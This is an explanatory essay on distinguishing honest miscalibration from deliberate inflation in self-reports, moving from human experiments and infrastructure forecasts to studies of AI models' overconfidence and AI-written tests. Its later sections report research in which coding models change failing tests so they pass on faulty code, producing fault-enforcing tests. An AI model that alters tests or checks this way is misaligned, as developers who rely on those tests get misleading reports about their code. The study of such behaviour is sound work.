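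A person who really never swears or litters also gets a high impression management score. Ingo Zettler and colleagues (2015) gave people a chance to cheat for money and found that high scorers were, if anything, less likely to cheat. Scores seem to reflect a fair amount of real virtue, at least when nothing depends on the answers.

The problem is that a questionnaire records only r, not p or b. Paulhus later came to think the two scales differed mainly in content, with one about being exceptionally capable and the other about being exceptionally good. He thought people could exaggerate on either scale, knowingly or unknowingly.

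### The report nobody opened

Gita runs an online shop, and her bonus depends on the year's results. Customers normally return about 2% of what they buy. There have been some complaints lately, and a report with the new figures is on her desk. Without opening it, she tells the board that returns are running at about 2%. The real figure is 12%. Was she honest?

One answer is that they can. On this view, Gita was careless, perhaps badly so, but she didn't lie, because she never saw the 12%. If she believes the 2%, her reporting gap is zero. Everybody leaves most things unchecked, and if failing to check made a statement dishonest, Ana would be a liar for not rereading her exam paper.

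Alternatively, she may have left the report closed because of what it might show. If she had been sure of the 2%, she would have had no reason to avoid the report. Suppose she thought there was a 40% chance that returns had jumped to 12%, and otherwise expected 2%. Her honest estimate would be 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 12 = 6%. Telling the board 2% created a reporting gap of four points in the flattering direction, even though she didn't know the true figure. The board will also assume that a manager who quotes a figure has checked it, and she knew she hadn't.

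Courts face the same problem and call it wilful blindness. In Global-Tech v. SEB, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Gita's 40% might not be enough to meet the first condition.

Both answers can be right, depending on what Gita suspected. If she suspected a problem and said 2% anyway, she inflated her report, and the closed envelope only gives her an excuse. But avoidance can also shape what she believes before she reports anything, like the hand-picked questions in the experiment by Soldà and colleagues. A manager who has spent years reading the encouraging reports first and never getting to the others may no longer suspect anything. Her statement to the board is then honest, though she didn't arrive at it honestly. If she has quietly set aside money for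 refunds, however, she suspected more than she told them.

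## How can error be told from inflation in people?

If Gita has set aside money for refunds, we know she didn't believe the figure she gave the board. People seldom leave evidence that clear, so researchers who want to know whether a self-assessment is sincere usually have to change part of the situation, such as the reward or the audience, and see whether the answer changes.

The exam example now has three students who say they scored 80 but actually scored 50. Ana misread several questions. The other two are versions of Ben. Lying Ben knows he got about 50, while sincere Ben has convinced himself he got 80 because he wants a place in the advanced class. To tell them apart, a test must make at least one of the three change their answer while another keeps theirs.

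### Paying for accuracy

If the teacher pays for accurate predictions, lying Ben can earn money by saying 50. Ana and sincere Ben will keep saying 80, because they think 80 is accurate.

An obvious payment scheme can reward exaggeration. Suppose the teacher asks students how likely they are to have passed, and fines them the distance between their answer and the result, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. A student who believes the chance is 0.6 and says so expects to lose 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the same student says 1, the expected loss is 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, so the student expects to lose less by claiming certainty.

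Squaring the distance fixes the problem. The expected losses from saying 0.6 and 0.9 are now

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

0.6 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.33

and for any belief b and report r, the expected loss is

b(1 − b) + (r − b)²

The first term comes from not knowing the result, and the student can't reduce it. The second is the square of the reporting gap, so the loss is smallest when the student reports b. This payment rule is the quadratic scoring rule. It is an example of a *proper scoring rule*, which gives people their best expected payoff when they state their true belief. It gives people a reason to report their beliefs honestly but doesn't help them form accurate ones.

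When Ehrlinger and colleagues offered up to $100 for accuracy, low scorers' estimates didn't fall, which suggests that those people were sincere. But liars' estimates won't fall either if the payment is too small. If the fine is €10 times the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, saying 0.9 instead of 0.6 costs lying Ben an average of 90 cents, and he would pay that for a place in the class.

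Researchers can't tell Ana from sincere Ben through payment alone either. They have to vary what people stand to gain, as in the Munich experiment on persuasion.

A payment rule can also create errors. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a popular variant of the quadratic rule, in which a better report raises the chance of winning a fixed prize. They told students in Pittsburgh the chance that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, then asked them to report that chance, which was shown on the screen. All the students were told that an honest answer gave them the best chance of winning $8, but one group also saw the exact chance of winning for each possible answer.

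In the group that saw those numbers, 41.5% of answers were false, compared with 21.7% in the group that didn't. Most of the difference came from cases where the true chance wasn't 50%. In those cases, the informed group's false answers leaned towards the middle.

The payoffs show why. If the chance of red is 80%, an honest answer wins 96% of the time when the urn is red and 36% of the time when it is blue, or 84% overall. Answering 70% wins 91% and 51% of the time, or 83% overall. People who shade their answer this way lose one percentage point overall but gain 15 when the urn is blue. Answering 50% gives a 75% chance of winning whether the urn is red or blue, and one participant gave this as the reason for sticking to 50%. A calculator that showed the overall chance of winning reduced the share of false answers, but only to 32.5%.

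Hedging can mislead researchers who use payment to detect inflation. Suppose Ana is sincerely 90% sure that she passed, but hedges and says 75% after reading the payment table. A researcher would wrongly conclude that 15 points of her confidence had been bluff. One check is to look at people who think they probably failed. Hedging should pull their answers up towards 50%, which giving up a bluff would not do.

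The distortion can also hide real overconfidence. Danz and colleagues reran a well-known experiment on gender and competition. Without the payoff numbers, men rated their chance of coming first about 15 percentage points higher than women who performed equally well. With the numbers, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed the pull to the centre by reanalyzing the original data, not by running a new experiment. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, compared several methods online and found that elaborate payment rules did not always produce better data than simply asking. A reasonable compromise is to tell people that honesty pays best and offer the details to anyone who wants them, as one person in 60 did in Pittsburgh.

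### Changing the audience

Lying Ben says 80 because the teacher is listening. If he writes his estimate on an anonymous slip, he gains nothing by inflating it. If he thinks the teacher has a working lie detector, he expects to get caught. In both cases his answer should fall. Ana's and sincere Ben's answers should not, because they already say what they believe.

Psychologists lack a reliable lie detector, but they can persuade participants that they have one. Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described this method in 1971 and called it the *bogus pipeline*. The researcher connects a participant to a machine with electrodes and says that it reads true attitudes. In a rigged demonstration, the machine appears to detect answers that the researcher secretly obtained beforehand. The participant then answers the real questions, believing that the machine will expose any lie.

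Alexander and Fisher (2003), in *Truth and Consequences*, used both methods to study what about 200 students said about their sex lives. Some thought another student might see their answers, some answered anonymously, and some sat attached to the fake lie detector. These are the average numbers of sexual partners they reported:

| | Someone might see | Anonymous | Fake lie detector |
|---|---|---|---|
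| Women | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Men | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

The women's answers rose across the three groups as lying became less useful or more risky. Honest miscounting should have produced about the same error in each group, so this pattern is what we'd expect if some women were deliberately understating the number. The exact figures are rough because the groups were small.

Riess and colleagues (1981) told people that they had done well or badly on a test and asked them to explain the result. People attached to the machine still took more credit for success than blame for failure, but the gap was smaller than among people who answered on paper. That suggests a mixture of sincere bias and deliberate spin, as in Cara's 70 that became an 80.

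A fake lie detector may also change more than honesty. An anxious student who believes she got 50 might say 40 to be safe. Another might think harder about the answer because a machine seems to be checking it, and so form a more accurate belief. Farh and Werbel's employees, who rated themselves less leniently when they expected a check, could have done the same. The method also needs participants who haven't heard of it, and psychology students may well have.

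### Asking about things that don't exist

In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) developed a measure from the trick of asking job applicants about invented tasks. They asked people how familiar they were with a long list of names, events and ideas, a fifth of which did not exist.

Claiming to know a real item is a *hit*, and claiming to know an invented one is a *false alarm*. Both are needed, because people who claim many real items may just know a lot. Suppose Hugo and Iris each see 50 real terms and 50 invented ones:

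| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Bias towards claiming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo | 25 of 50 (50%) | 8 of 50 (16%) | 0.99 | −0.50 |
| Iris | 42 of 50 (84%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 0.99 | +0.50 |

Here d′, which measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones in the Edinburgh puzzles, measures how well they tell real terms from invented ones. It is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, after each percentage is converted to its position on a bell curve. The average of the two positions gives the bias. Iris claims 17 more real terms than Hugo because she says yes more easily, but she is no better at telling real terms from invented ones.

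Iris may still be honest. An invented term such as "annualized credit" sounds like several real ones, so she may feel that she has met it somewhere. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) found good evidence for this in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*. They gave some people an easy geography quiz, which made them feel knowledgeable, and those people then claimed to recognise more nonexistent American places, although nobody had offered them anything for doing so. They seem to have reasoned that because they knew a lot about geography, they probably knew the town.

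Researchers still disagree about whether over-claiming scores can detect deliberate faking. Bing and colleagues (2011) found that the scores helped to correct personality tests for faking, but Feeney and Goffin (2015) found little evidence that the scores tracked how much people faked. The choice of items may partly explain the disagreement, since someone faking to get a sales job has no reason to claim knowledge of invented physicists. Invented items test motive better when researchers give the same list to people with and without something to gain. Honest false familiarity should produce about as many false alarms in both groups, while deliberate inflation should produce more among people with something to gain. However, sincere applicants might also claim more if wanting the job makes the invented terms feel familiar.

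### The direction of errors in a group

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013), in *Lies in Disguise*, measured lying in a group without identifying individual liars. They had Swiss students roll a die in private and report the number. A one paid one franc, a two paid two, and so on up to five, but a six paid nothing. Almost nobody would misread a die, so if hundreds of students reported honestly, each number should appear in about 16.7% of the reports.

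About 35% of the students reported a five and 6.4% reported a six. A six paid nothing, so those who reported one were presumably honest. Honest students would report a six one time in six, so an estimated 38.4% (6 × 6.4%) of the students were fully honest. About 27% reported a four, also well above the 16.7% expected from honest reports. Some students apparently lied but stopped short of the maximum, perhaps because a four looks less suspicious.

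*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) pooled 90 such studies, with more than 44,000 participants. On average, people passed up about three-quarters of the money they could have gained by lying. Larger prizes made little difference to how much people lied, which doesn't fit the earlier model in which inflation rises with the benefit a. Perhaps a lie feels worse when more money is at stake, so k rises with a. Whatever the reason, researchers who raise the stakes and see no change can't conclude that nobody was lying.

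The die-roll method depends on knowing what honest reports would look like, which we know for a die but not for exam predictions, because honest students may share the same optimism. Random noise cancels out across a class, so a lopsided set of predictions must have some other cause. But Ana's misreading, sincere Ben's wishful thinking and lying Ben's bluff all push the average up, so we can't distinguish them by the direction of the error.

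### Teaching the skill

Ana honestly overestimates her exam score, so seeing her marked practice papers should lower her estimate. Ben is lying and already knows his score, so the papers won't stop him from saying 80 as long as it benefits him. If an overestimate shrinks after teaching, at least some of it probably came from a mistaken belief.

The students have to rate the *same* work again. If they sit a new exam after the lesson, their scores may rise to meet their predictions, and the gap will shrink even though they are no better at judging their own work. Kruger and Dunning avoided this by having students re-mark a finished test.

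In *Training Metacognition in the Classroom*, Miller and Geraci (2011) asked students in a real course to predict their marks on several exams and offered extra credit for accuracy. The students' predictions did not improve when they got very little feedback, despite the extra credit. When the feedback became more concrete, the weaker students' predictions got closer to their marks, even though their marks didn't rise. Since the reward did not improve predictions by itself, those students probably lacked the information to predict accurately, rather than hiding what they knew.

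Teaching separates Ana from sincere Ben less well. Detailed model answers leave him less room for wishful thinking, so his estimate may fall too. Even lying Ben may lower his estimate if the lesson makes him think the teacher will now check. A cautious design would teach half the class, keep everything else the same and collect the new estimates anonymously.

### Ninety billion dollars of forecasts

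Outside the laboratory, researchers often have only forecasts and outcomes. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, collected both for 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries, worth $90 billion in total. A project looks better when its forecast cost is lower, so strategic inflation here means forecasting too low a cost.

Construction cost more than forecast in 86% of the projects, and on average it cost 28% more. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Overruns had not shrunk in 70 years.

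In the article subtitled "Error or Lie?", Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude by elimination that forecasters are lying. They argue that honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the truth and shrink as methods improve. Honest optimism could explain why the errors are one-sided, but they find it hard to believe that a whole profession could stay optimistic for 70 years without noticing. Low forecasts help projects win approval, and the penalties for getting them wrong are usually slight, so they infer that forecasters have learned to underestimate.

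They add that this isn't final proof, and that somebody should ask large numbers of forecasters about their intentions. Martin Wachs had already done this on a small scale in the United States. Planners and engineers told him they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors, and one admitted to repeatedly lowering the forecast costs and raising the forecast passenger numbers for a project a local politician wanted. These accounts are much better evidence of lying than any overrun, because they are about what the forecasters believed, but they come from only a few projects.

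The difference between rail and road forecasts may also help tell error from inflation. American states receive most of their road money by formula, while rail projects more often have to win a vote or a grant. If forecasters lie to win approval, rail forecasts should be further off than road forecasts, and they are. Flyvbjerg and colleagues offer this explanation only as speculation, and rail differs from roads in other ways that could also explain the gap.

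### Why one-sided errors don't prove lying

The argument by elimination needs every honest explanation to fail, and at least three of them don't.

Honest optimism is one-sided by definition. Experience may not cure it, because a large project can take a decade or more, so a forecaster may see few results in a whole career, and it's easy to blame each overrun on bad luck. Flyvbjerg himself seems to have moved towards this explanation, as *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) names behavioural bias as the root cause. Much the same record of overruns has thus been used to support both answers to the question in the 2002 subtitle, "Error or Lie?"

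Overruns can also appear when forecasters are neither lying nor optimistic. Suppose ten tunnels would each cost 100 million. Engineers estimate five at 80 million and five at 120 million, so their estimates are right on average. The government builds the five with the lower estimates. All five go 25% over budget, and nobody finds out that the other five would have cost less than estimated.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, prove that this happens whenever noisy forecasts influence which projects go ahead. The effect is related to regression to the mean, and to the example of the teacher who looks only at the students with the highest guesses. To see how large it could be, they took 461 projects proposed for Sweden's transport plan, added random errors to the costs and benefits, and picked the 100 that looked best. When the errors had a standard deviation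 of about 30%, the chosen projects overran by about 15% on average. When it was 50%, they overran by about 30%. Requiring a higher ratio of benefits to costs makes the overruns worse, because a project then needs a luckier forecast to qualify.

Selection can also explain the lack of progress. Forecasters whose estimates are right on average have no bias to correct, and the overruns will continue as long as the estimates stay equally noisy. Eliasson and Fosgerau think deception does occur, and say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion.

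The third explanation is that costs are lopsided. Suppose a tunnel costs 100 million nine times out of ten, and 300 million when the rock turns out to be bad. The most likely cost is 100 million but the average is 120 million, so an honest engineer who always forecasts the most likely cost will see an average overrun of 20%. This can't fully explain the overruns, because this engineer is right nine times in ten and Flyvbjerg's forecasters were too low 86% of the time. But Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, found signs of lopsided costs in Sweden. Costs rose by almost 60% on average between a project's first appearance in the national plan and the point where it was ready to build, yet for half of the projects they rose by 20% or less.

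A lopsided risk also makes it harder to say what counts as a lie. When the company behind the Channel Tunnel sold shares in 1987, it told investors that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs. The tunnel cost twice the forecast. Someone who quotes the best-case cost, knowing the audience will take it as the expected cost, is like Ben reporting that he passed an exam he wrote himself.

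### The dispute with Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked the 2002 article in a 2018 reply that compared its conclusions to "fake news". They questioned its methods and called "error or lie" a false choice because it leaves out how people plan and buy large projects. Designs can change along the way, as when planners in Los Angeles added safer crossings, better pavements and fences to a light rail line. The cost went up because they were building something different. In the terms used here, p moved after the forecaster reported r, so the difference between them was neither a belief error nor a reporting gap.

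Flyvbjerg's team had anticipated this point in 2002. They answered that promoters often leave out safety and environmental work they know will be needed, then add it bit by bit once the project is under way. That surely happens sometimes, but to tell a planned omission from a real change of mind, we'd again have to know what the promoters expected at the start.

Flyvbjerg's side then listed 14 statistical errors in the reply. In *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) countered that the evidence for the *planning fallacy*, people's tendency to underestimate what their own plans will take, rests on flawed methods. In *On de-bunking “Fake News” in the post-truth era*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2019) complained that their critics had quietly corrected one error and ignored the other 13. Some of the points matter for measuring overruns. For example,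 a standard deviation describes costs poorly when a few projects go disastrously wrong. But none of this shows what any forecaster believed.

The choice of starting point affects the result more. Eliasson compared the final costs of 276 Swedish projects finished between 2004 and 2022 with the estimates at the government's formal go-ahead. The average overrun was 4% and the median 1%. Most of the increase had come earlier, during planning. Sweden may just forecast better than most countries, but a researcher who measured only from the go-ahead would find almost no overrun to explain. Eliasson thinks the early estimates are the ones that matter, since the government rarely cancels a project once it is in the plan.

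He also asks who would gain from a low estimate. Sweden's Transport Administration, which makes the estimates, has little reason to lie because its budget doesn't depend on any single project, but a town that wants a new railway has plenty of reason to. He doubts that anyone can establish how much of the underestimation comes from optimism, misrepresentation or selection.

That may be too pessimistic for individual projects. Internal papers could show that a promoter had a higher private estimate, just as Gita's refund money would show what she expected. An audit could compare forecasts before and after a change in how projects win funding. Collecting more forecasts and final costs won't settle the question, because the data would still contain only r and p.

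### What each test can tell

The table shows what should happen to an inflated self-assessment under each test. The last row is the design of the Munich experiment.

| Test | Honest miscalibration (Ana) | Motivated belief (sincere Ben) | Strategic inflation (lying Ben) | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for accuracy | No change | No change once the belief has formed | Falls | Payment too small; hedging towards 50% |
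| Make answers anonymous, or pretend to detect lies | No change | Little change | Falls | People think harder or confess too much |
| Ask about invented things, with and without a reward | Same false claims either way | Perhaps more with a reward | More with a reward | Items that don't matter for the reward |
| Check the direction of errors in a group | Noise cancels, optimism doesn't | One-sided | One-sided | Selection; lopsided risks |
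| Teach the skill and re-rate the same work | Falls | May fall | No change while lying pays | People expect a check |
| Give a random half something to gain, then ask everyone privately | No difference between halves | Higher in the half with something to gain | Little difference | Some people still want to look consistent |

Most of these tests can detect inflation in a group but can't identify who inflated. If a class lowers its average prediction by 10 points when the answers become anonymous, some students were probably inflating, but the average doesn't show which ones. The die experiment has the same limit. 35% of participants reported a five, and if everyone who rolled a five admitted it, 16.7% of participants did so truthfully. Accusing any one of those who reported a five would therefore be wrong almost half the time.

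Repeated reports can provide evidence that a particular person is lying. Someone who reports a five on five die rolls in a row has either lied or had a 1-in-7,776 run of luck. Self-assessments rarely provide such evidence, because a student who overestimates their scores on five exams in a row may be making the same honest mistake each time.

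## How does an AI write weak tests by mistake?

Language models sometimes misjudge their own work. A model that wrongly assesses its code as correct is unlikely to write a test that would expose the fault.

### How well do models judge their own answers?

How well an AI judges its own answers depends on the model and the task. For *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state how likely each answer was to be right. They scored the replies with the squared-distance rule, under which 0 is perfect and someone who picks one of the four options at random and always says 25% gets 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer (0.105), but five of the 15 did worse than the random guesser.

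The calibration of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 varied widely between tasks. When it had to tell AI-generated portraits from real ones, its average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). On the question-answering tasks in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), its confidence was about 98% and its accuracy about 82%.

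The gap was much bigger in research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a version of GPT-5.6 to list 100 unsolved problems that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model's average estimate for the other 87 was 61.7%, and it solved nine of them, or 10.3%. An estimate of 50% for every problem would have scored better under the squared-distance rule.

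Some of this overconfidence may come from how the model chose the problems. If its estimates for all open problems were noisy but right on average, the ones above 50% would still tend to be too high, for the same reason that the cheapest-looking tunnels went over budget. We can't tell from the study how much this matters, because it has no estimates below 50%.

The estimates still distinguished solved problems from unsolved ones to some extent. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-5.6 was therefore less like Dev than like Eva, who was overconfident but still less confident when she was wrong.

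Coding agents have done worse than this. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 software tasks, then asked a fresh copy of each model to read the finished patch (the edits to the code) and estimate the chance that it worked.

| Model | Patches that worked | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
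| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

These reviewers could hardly tell good patches from bad. A working patch got a higher estimate than a failed one only 51% to 58% of the time. They did slightly better, at 53% to 64%, when they had seen only the task, although the difference is within the margin of error. Perhaps a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. In one case the estimate rose from 45% before there was a patch to 82% after, but the patch failed.

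Sometimes a model could have found a mistake but didn't look for it. One reviewer gave a patch an 85% chance of being correct. Another copy of the same model, told to look for bugs first, gave it 25% because it noticed that a later function would leave out the data the patch had added. But the instruction didn't always help models tell good patches from bad ones, and with GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered the estimates for both by about the same amount.

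The models seem to believe these estimates, in the functional sense that they act on them. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of coding jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. All the models overestimated their chances, and they chose jobs roughly as someone with those estimates should. If they had knowingly overstated their chances, they should have turned down many of the jobs they said they could do.

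After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer jobs, although its stated confidence fell only a little. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion. But it could also be a reporting gap, in which the estimate guiding the model's choices fell further than its stated confidence.

### Do coding models show the Dunning–Kruger effect?

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) concludes that they do. The researchers gave six language models multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages and measured confidence in two ways. For *absolute* confidence, the model gave a number between 0 and 1 with each answer. For *relative* confidence, it compared two questions at a time and picked the one it was more confident about. The researchers used a rating system like the one for chess players to turn these choices into a score for each question, then rescaled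 the scores to run from 0 to 1.

Weaker models, such as Mistral and Phi-3, overestimated their performance, while GPT-4o's confidence was closer to its results. Models were also more overconfident in rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog than in Python and JavaScript, where they did well.

The regression objection applies here too. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 80% in every language, but its accuracy is 90% in Python and 50% in COBOL. It is underconfident by 10 points in Python and overconfident by 30 in COBOL. This produces the Dunning–Kruger pattern only because the model's confidence is the same everywhere, as it was for the hospital visitors who all rated themselves 7 out of 10. The paper leaves open whether the effect in models is purely statistical.

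The relative measure makes the problem worse. It rates each question only against the model's other questions, so the average rating tends to be near the middle of the scale however accurate the model is. A model that gets 30% right will look overconfident and one that gets 90% right will look underconfident, even if both can estimate their accuracy perfectly. This could be why the strongest models in the study seemed underconfident on this measure but not on the other.

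The paper's correlations don't support its headline either. The paper defines overestimation as absolute confidence minus relative confidence, which leaves out actual performance. By that definition, overestimation rises with performance (a correlation of 0.775), the reverse of the Dunning–Kruger effect. The paper also gives identical figures for the comparisons across languages and across models, probably because one set was copied from the other. Both include a p-value of about 0.00000002, which is too small for a comparison of six models, because two rankings of six would match or reverse perfectly by chance about once in 360 tries.

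A better test would check whether a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well in COBOL than in Python, as the double burden predicts. But the cause makes little difference to someone who relies on a model's COBOL. Either way, the code is more likely to be wrong than the model's Python, and the model's confidence gives little warning of errors.

### One discount, four tests

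Suppose a shop's specification requires a 10% discount on orders of 100 or more. An agent writes a function that gives the discount only when the total is *more than* 100. The function is right for almost every order, but it charges 100 for an order of exactly 100, which should cost 90.

Here are four tests that the agent might write, with what happens when each runs on the faulty function and on a corrected one:

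| Test | Faulty code | Corrected code | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order of 150 costs 135 | Passes | Passes | Misses the fault |
| An order of 100 costs 100 | Passes | Fails | Fault-enforcing |
| An order of 100 costs 90 | Fails | Passes | Fault-revealing |
| An order of 100 costs 80 | Fails | Fails | Invalid |

The first two are both weak tests, because faulty code can pass them, but the second does more damage. The test with the order of 150 is correct but doesn't check the boundary. The *fault-enforcing test* records the wrong price as the right one, so if a developer later fixes the function, this test will fail and make the fix look like a mistake.

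As with the sales-tax test, neither shows whether the agent knew about the fault.

### The same misreading twice

The simplest honest explanation is that the agent misread "100 or more" as "more than 100". It then wrote the code it thought the shop wanted and tested for the price it thought was right. This is the double burden Ana faced in the exam.

Suppose an agent misreads one requirement in ten. If an equally careless but independent reader wrote the tests, both would misread the same requirement only one time in a hundred. If the agent bases both the code and the tests on the same reading, the tests miss the error one time in ten.

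A second model is not fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they tend to give the same wrong answer. The overlap was larger between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. So a better tester would have fewer blind spots but might share more of the coder's.

Sometimes the instructions don't specify what should happen. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, gave models short requests for small programs. One was for a function that turns a range such as "3-6" into a list of numbers. The request didn't specify how to handle a malformed range such as "1-2-3", and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code that crashed on it with an obscure error message. A fuller specification, which the coding model never saw, covered such cases.

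The researchers then compared testers that had different information about the same 30 bugs. A tester that planned its cases carefully but had only the request caught 2 of them. It caught 27 when given the full specification as a plain paragraph. More effort didn't make up for the missing information. Even eight sets of tests written without the specification caught far fewer bugs together than one set written with it.

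Testers without the specification also rejected correct programs. In the main comparison, their tests rejected 33% of them, while tests written from the specification rejected none. A tester that doesn't know the right answer has to guess, and a wrong guess can reject correct code as well as accept faulty code. Missing information alone therefore doesn't explain why an agent's tests would consistently favour its own code.

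### When the code becomes the answer key

A tester that can see the code can easily fill in an expected result by working out what the code does. If the function charges 100 for an order of 100, the tester enters 100 as the expected result.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write solutions to programming tasks, kept only the faulty ones, and asked the same models for tests. When a model wrote its tests in the same conversation, after the faulty code, the tests caught about 14% of the faults. When it started afresh with only the task description, they caught about 25%.

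The difference seems to come from seeing the code rather than from the order of work. In a separate comparison in which all the tests came from fresh conversations, showing the model the code along with the description cut detection by about 13 percentage points. Removing the description made little further difference, so the models apparently made little use of it once they could see the code. Asking them to reason step by step or to check their own tests didn't close the gap.

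Konstantinou and colleagues also looked at why tests missed faults. A test can fail to use an input that triggers the fault, like the order of 150, or it can use that input but check for the wrong result. Tests written from the description alone caught the most faults, even though they often triggered the fault less frequently than the others. So the tests written with the code in view triggered the faults but checked for the wrong results.

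Missing inputs can still be common. *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Unit Test Generation* (2024) examined defects that working tests by older models had missed, and in about 75% of cases the tests lacked the input that would have exposed the defect. The 25% from Konstantinou's team is also low for a tester that never saw the faulty code, partly because the team deliberately chose faults that were hard to find. The same model had also already got every task in the set wrong, so a fresh copy may have misread the description again.

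Copying the code is sometimes correct. If the shop decides next year that only orders above 100 qualify, the tests should change along with the function. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) made deliberate changes of this kind, such as moving a boundary by one, and treated tests that followed the new code as correct. A model can't determine from the code alone whether "more than 100" is a new policy or an old mistake.

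### Keeping only the tests that pass

Many automated testing tools make this worse by repairing or discarding any new test that fails. They are built for *regression testing*, which means checking that later changes don't break what already works, so they treat the present code as correct and the failing test as broken.

In the discount example, suppose the model first writes the fault-revealing test, which expects an order of 100 to cost 90. The function charges 100, so the test fails. The tool reports the failure and prompts the model for a test that passes, so the model changes 90 to 100, which makes the test fault-enforcing. The test now passes, and the tool keeps it.

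Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied how often such tests appear. They used 145 pull requests, which are batches of changes that developers propose to add to a project, from three widely used Python projects. Their experiment went like this:

1. They made small changes to the new code, such as reversing a comparison, to create more than 60,000 faulty versions.
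2. They kept a faulty version only if the project's existing tests missed the fault and a language model that saw both versions could write a test that caught it.
3. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the old code and the faulty new code, but never the correct new code, and asked for a test of the changed lines.
4. The model had up to six turns to get its test to pass on the faulty code.
5. They ran the final test on the faulty and the correct code and sorted it into one of the four types in the discount table.

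| Type of test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes on both versions | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both versions | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that enforced a fault were between 3.5 and 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed one, and some required very strange behaviour. In SciPy, for example, one fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so ordinary use of a function caused an error, and the model wrote a test that required that error.

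Charoosaei and colleagues call a test "weak" only if it passes on both versions. The broader definition used for the discount tests also counts fault-enforcing tests, which brings the share of weak tests to about 81% for SciPy, 78% for Qiskit and 58% for pandas.

The researchers acknowledge that the keep-if-passing rule partly produces these results. A test that passes on the faulty code can't be fault-revealing, so applying the rule strictly would have left no fault-revealing tests. The 2.4% to 4.8% are tests that still failed after six turns. An ordinary tool would have discarded them, but the researchers kept them to count them. The experiment doesn't show how many of the fault-enforcing tests copied the fault from the start and how many began as correct tests that the model changed to make them pass.

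That difference matters for judging honesty, because a model that has read "100 or more" in the specification and then changes 90 to 100 may be able to tell that the new test is wrong. The model in this experiment saw only old code and faulty new code, so it usually had no clear statement of the right answer to ignore.

There are other reasons not to apply the percentages to all AI-written tests. The study used one fairly small model, and a stronger one might detect more faults. The faults were also artificial, and some were more obvious than those a programmer would make.

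### How long do the faults last?

Charoosaei and colleagues tracked 2,480 pairs of a fault and its fault-enforcing test through later versions of each project, for up to 14 months. They inserted the same fault into each version and reran the test. At the end, between 83% and 91% of the tests still passed with the fault present. Nearly all the other pairs dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code for other reasons, and only seven tests began to detect their fault.

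Tests written by the projects' own developers later caught the fault in 36% of the SciPy pairs, but in only 6% of the Qiskit pairs and 8% of the pandas pairs.

These figures show that ordinary changes to a project rarely disturb a fault-enforcing test. They don't show that a real bug would last as long, because the faults existed only in the researchers' copies, where no user complained about them and no developer tried to fix them. In the shop, somebody would probably notice eventually that an order of exactly 100 got no discount. When a developer corrected the function, the fault-enforcing test would fail, and the developer would have to work out whether the correction or the test was wrong.

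### Why a high score can hide the fault

Developers could try to spot a poor set of tests with the most common measure, *coverage*, which is the share of the code that runs during the tests. In the discount example, one test with an order of 150 and another with an order of 50 together run every line of the function, so coverage is 100% even though the tests miss the fault.

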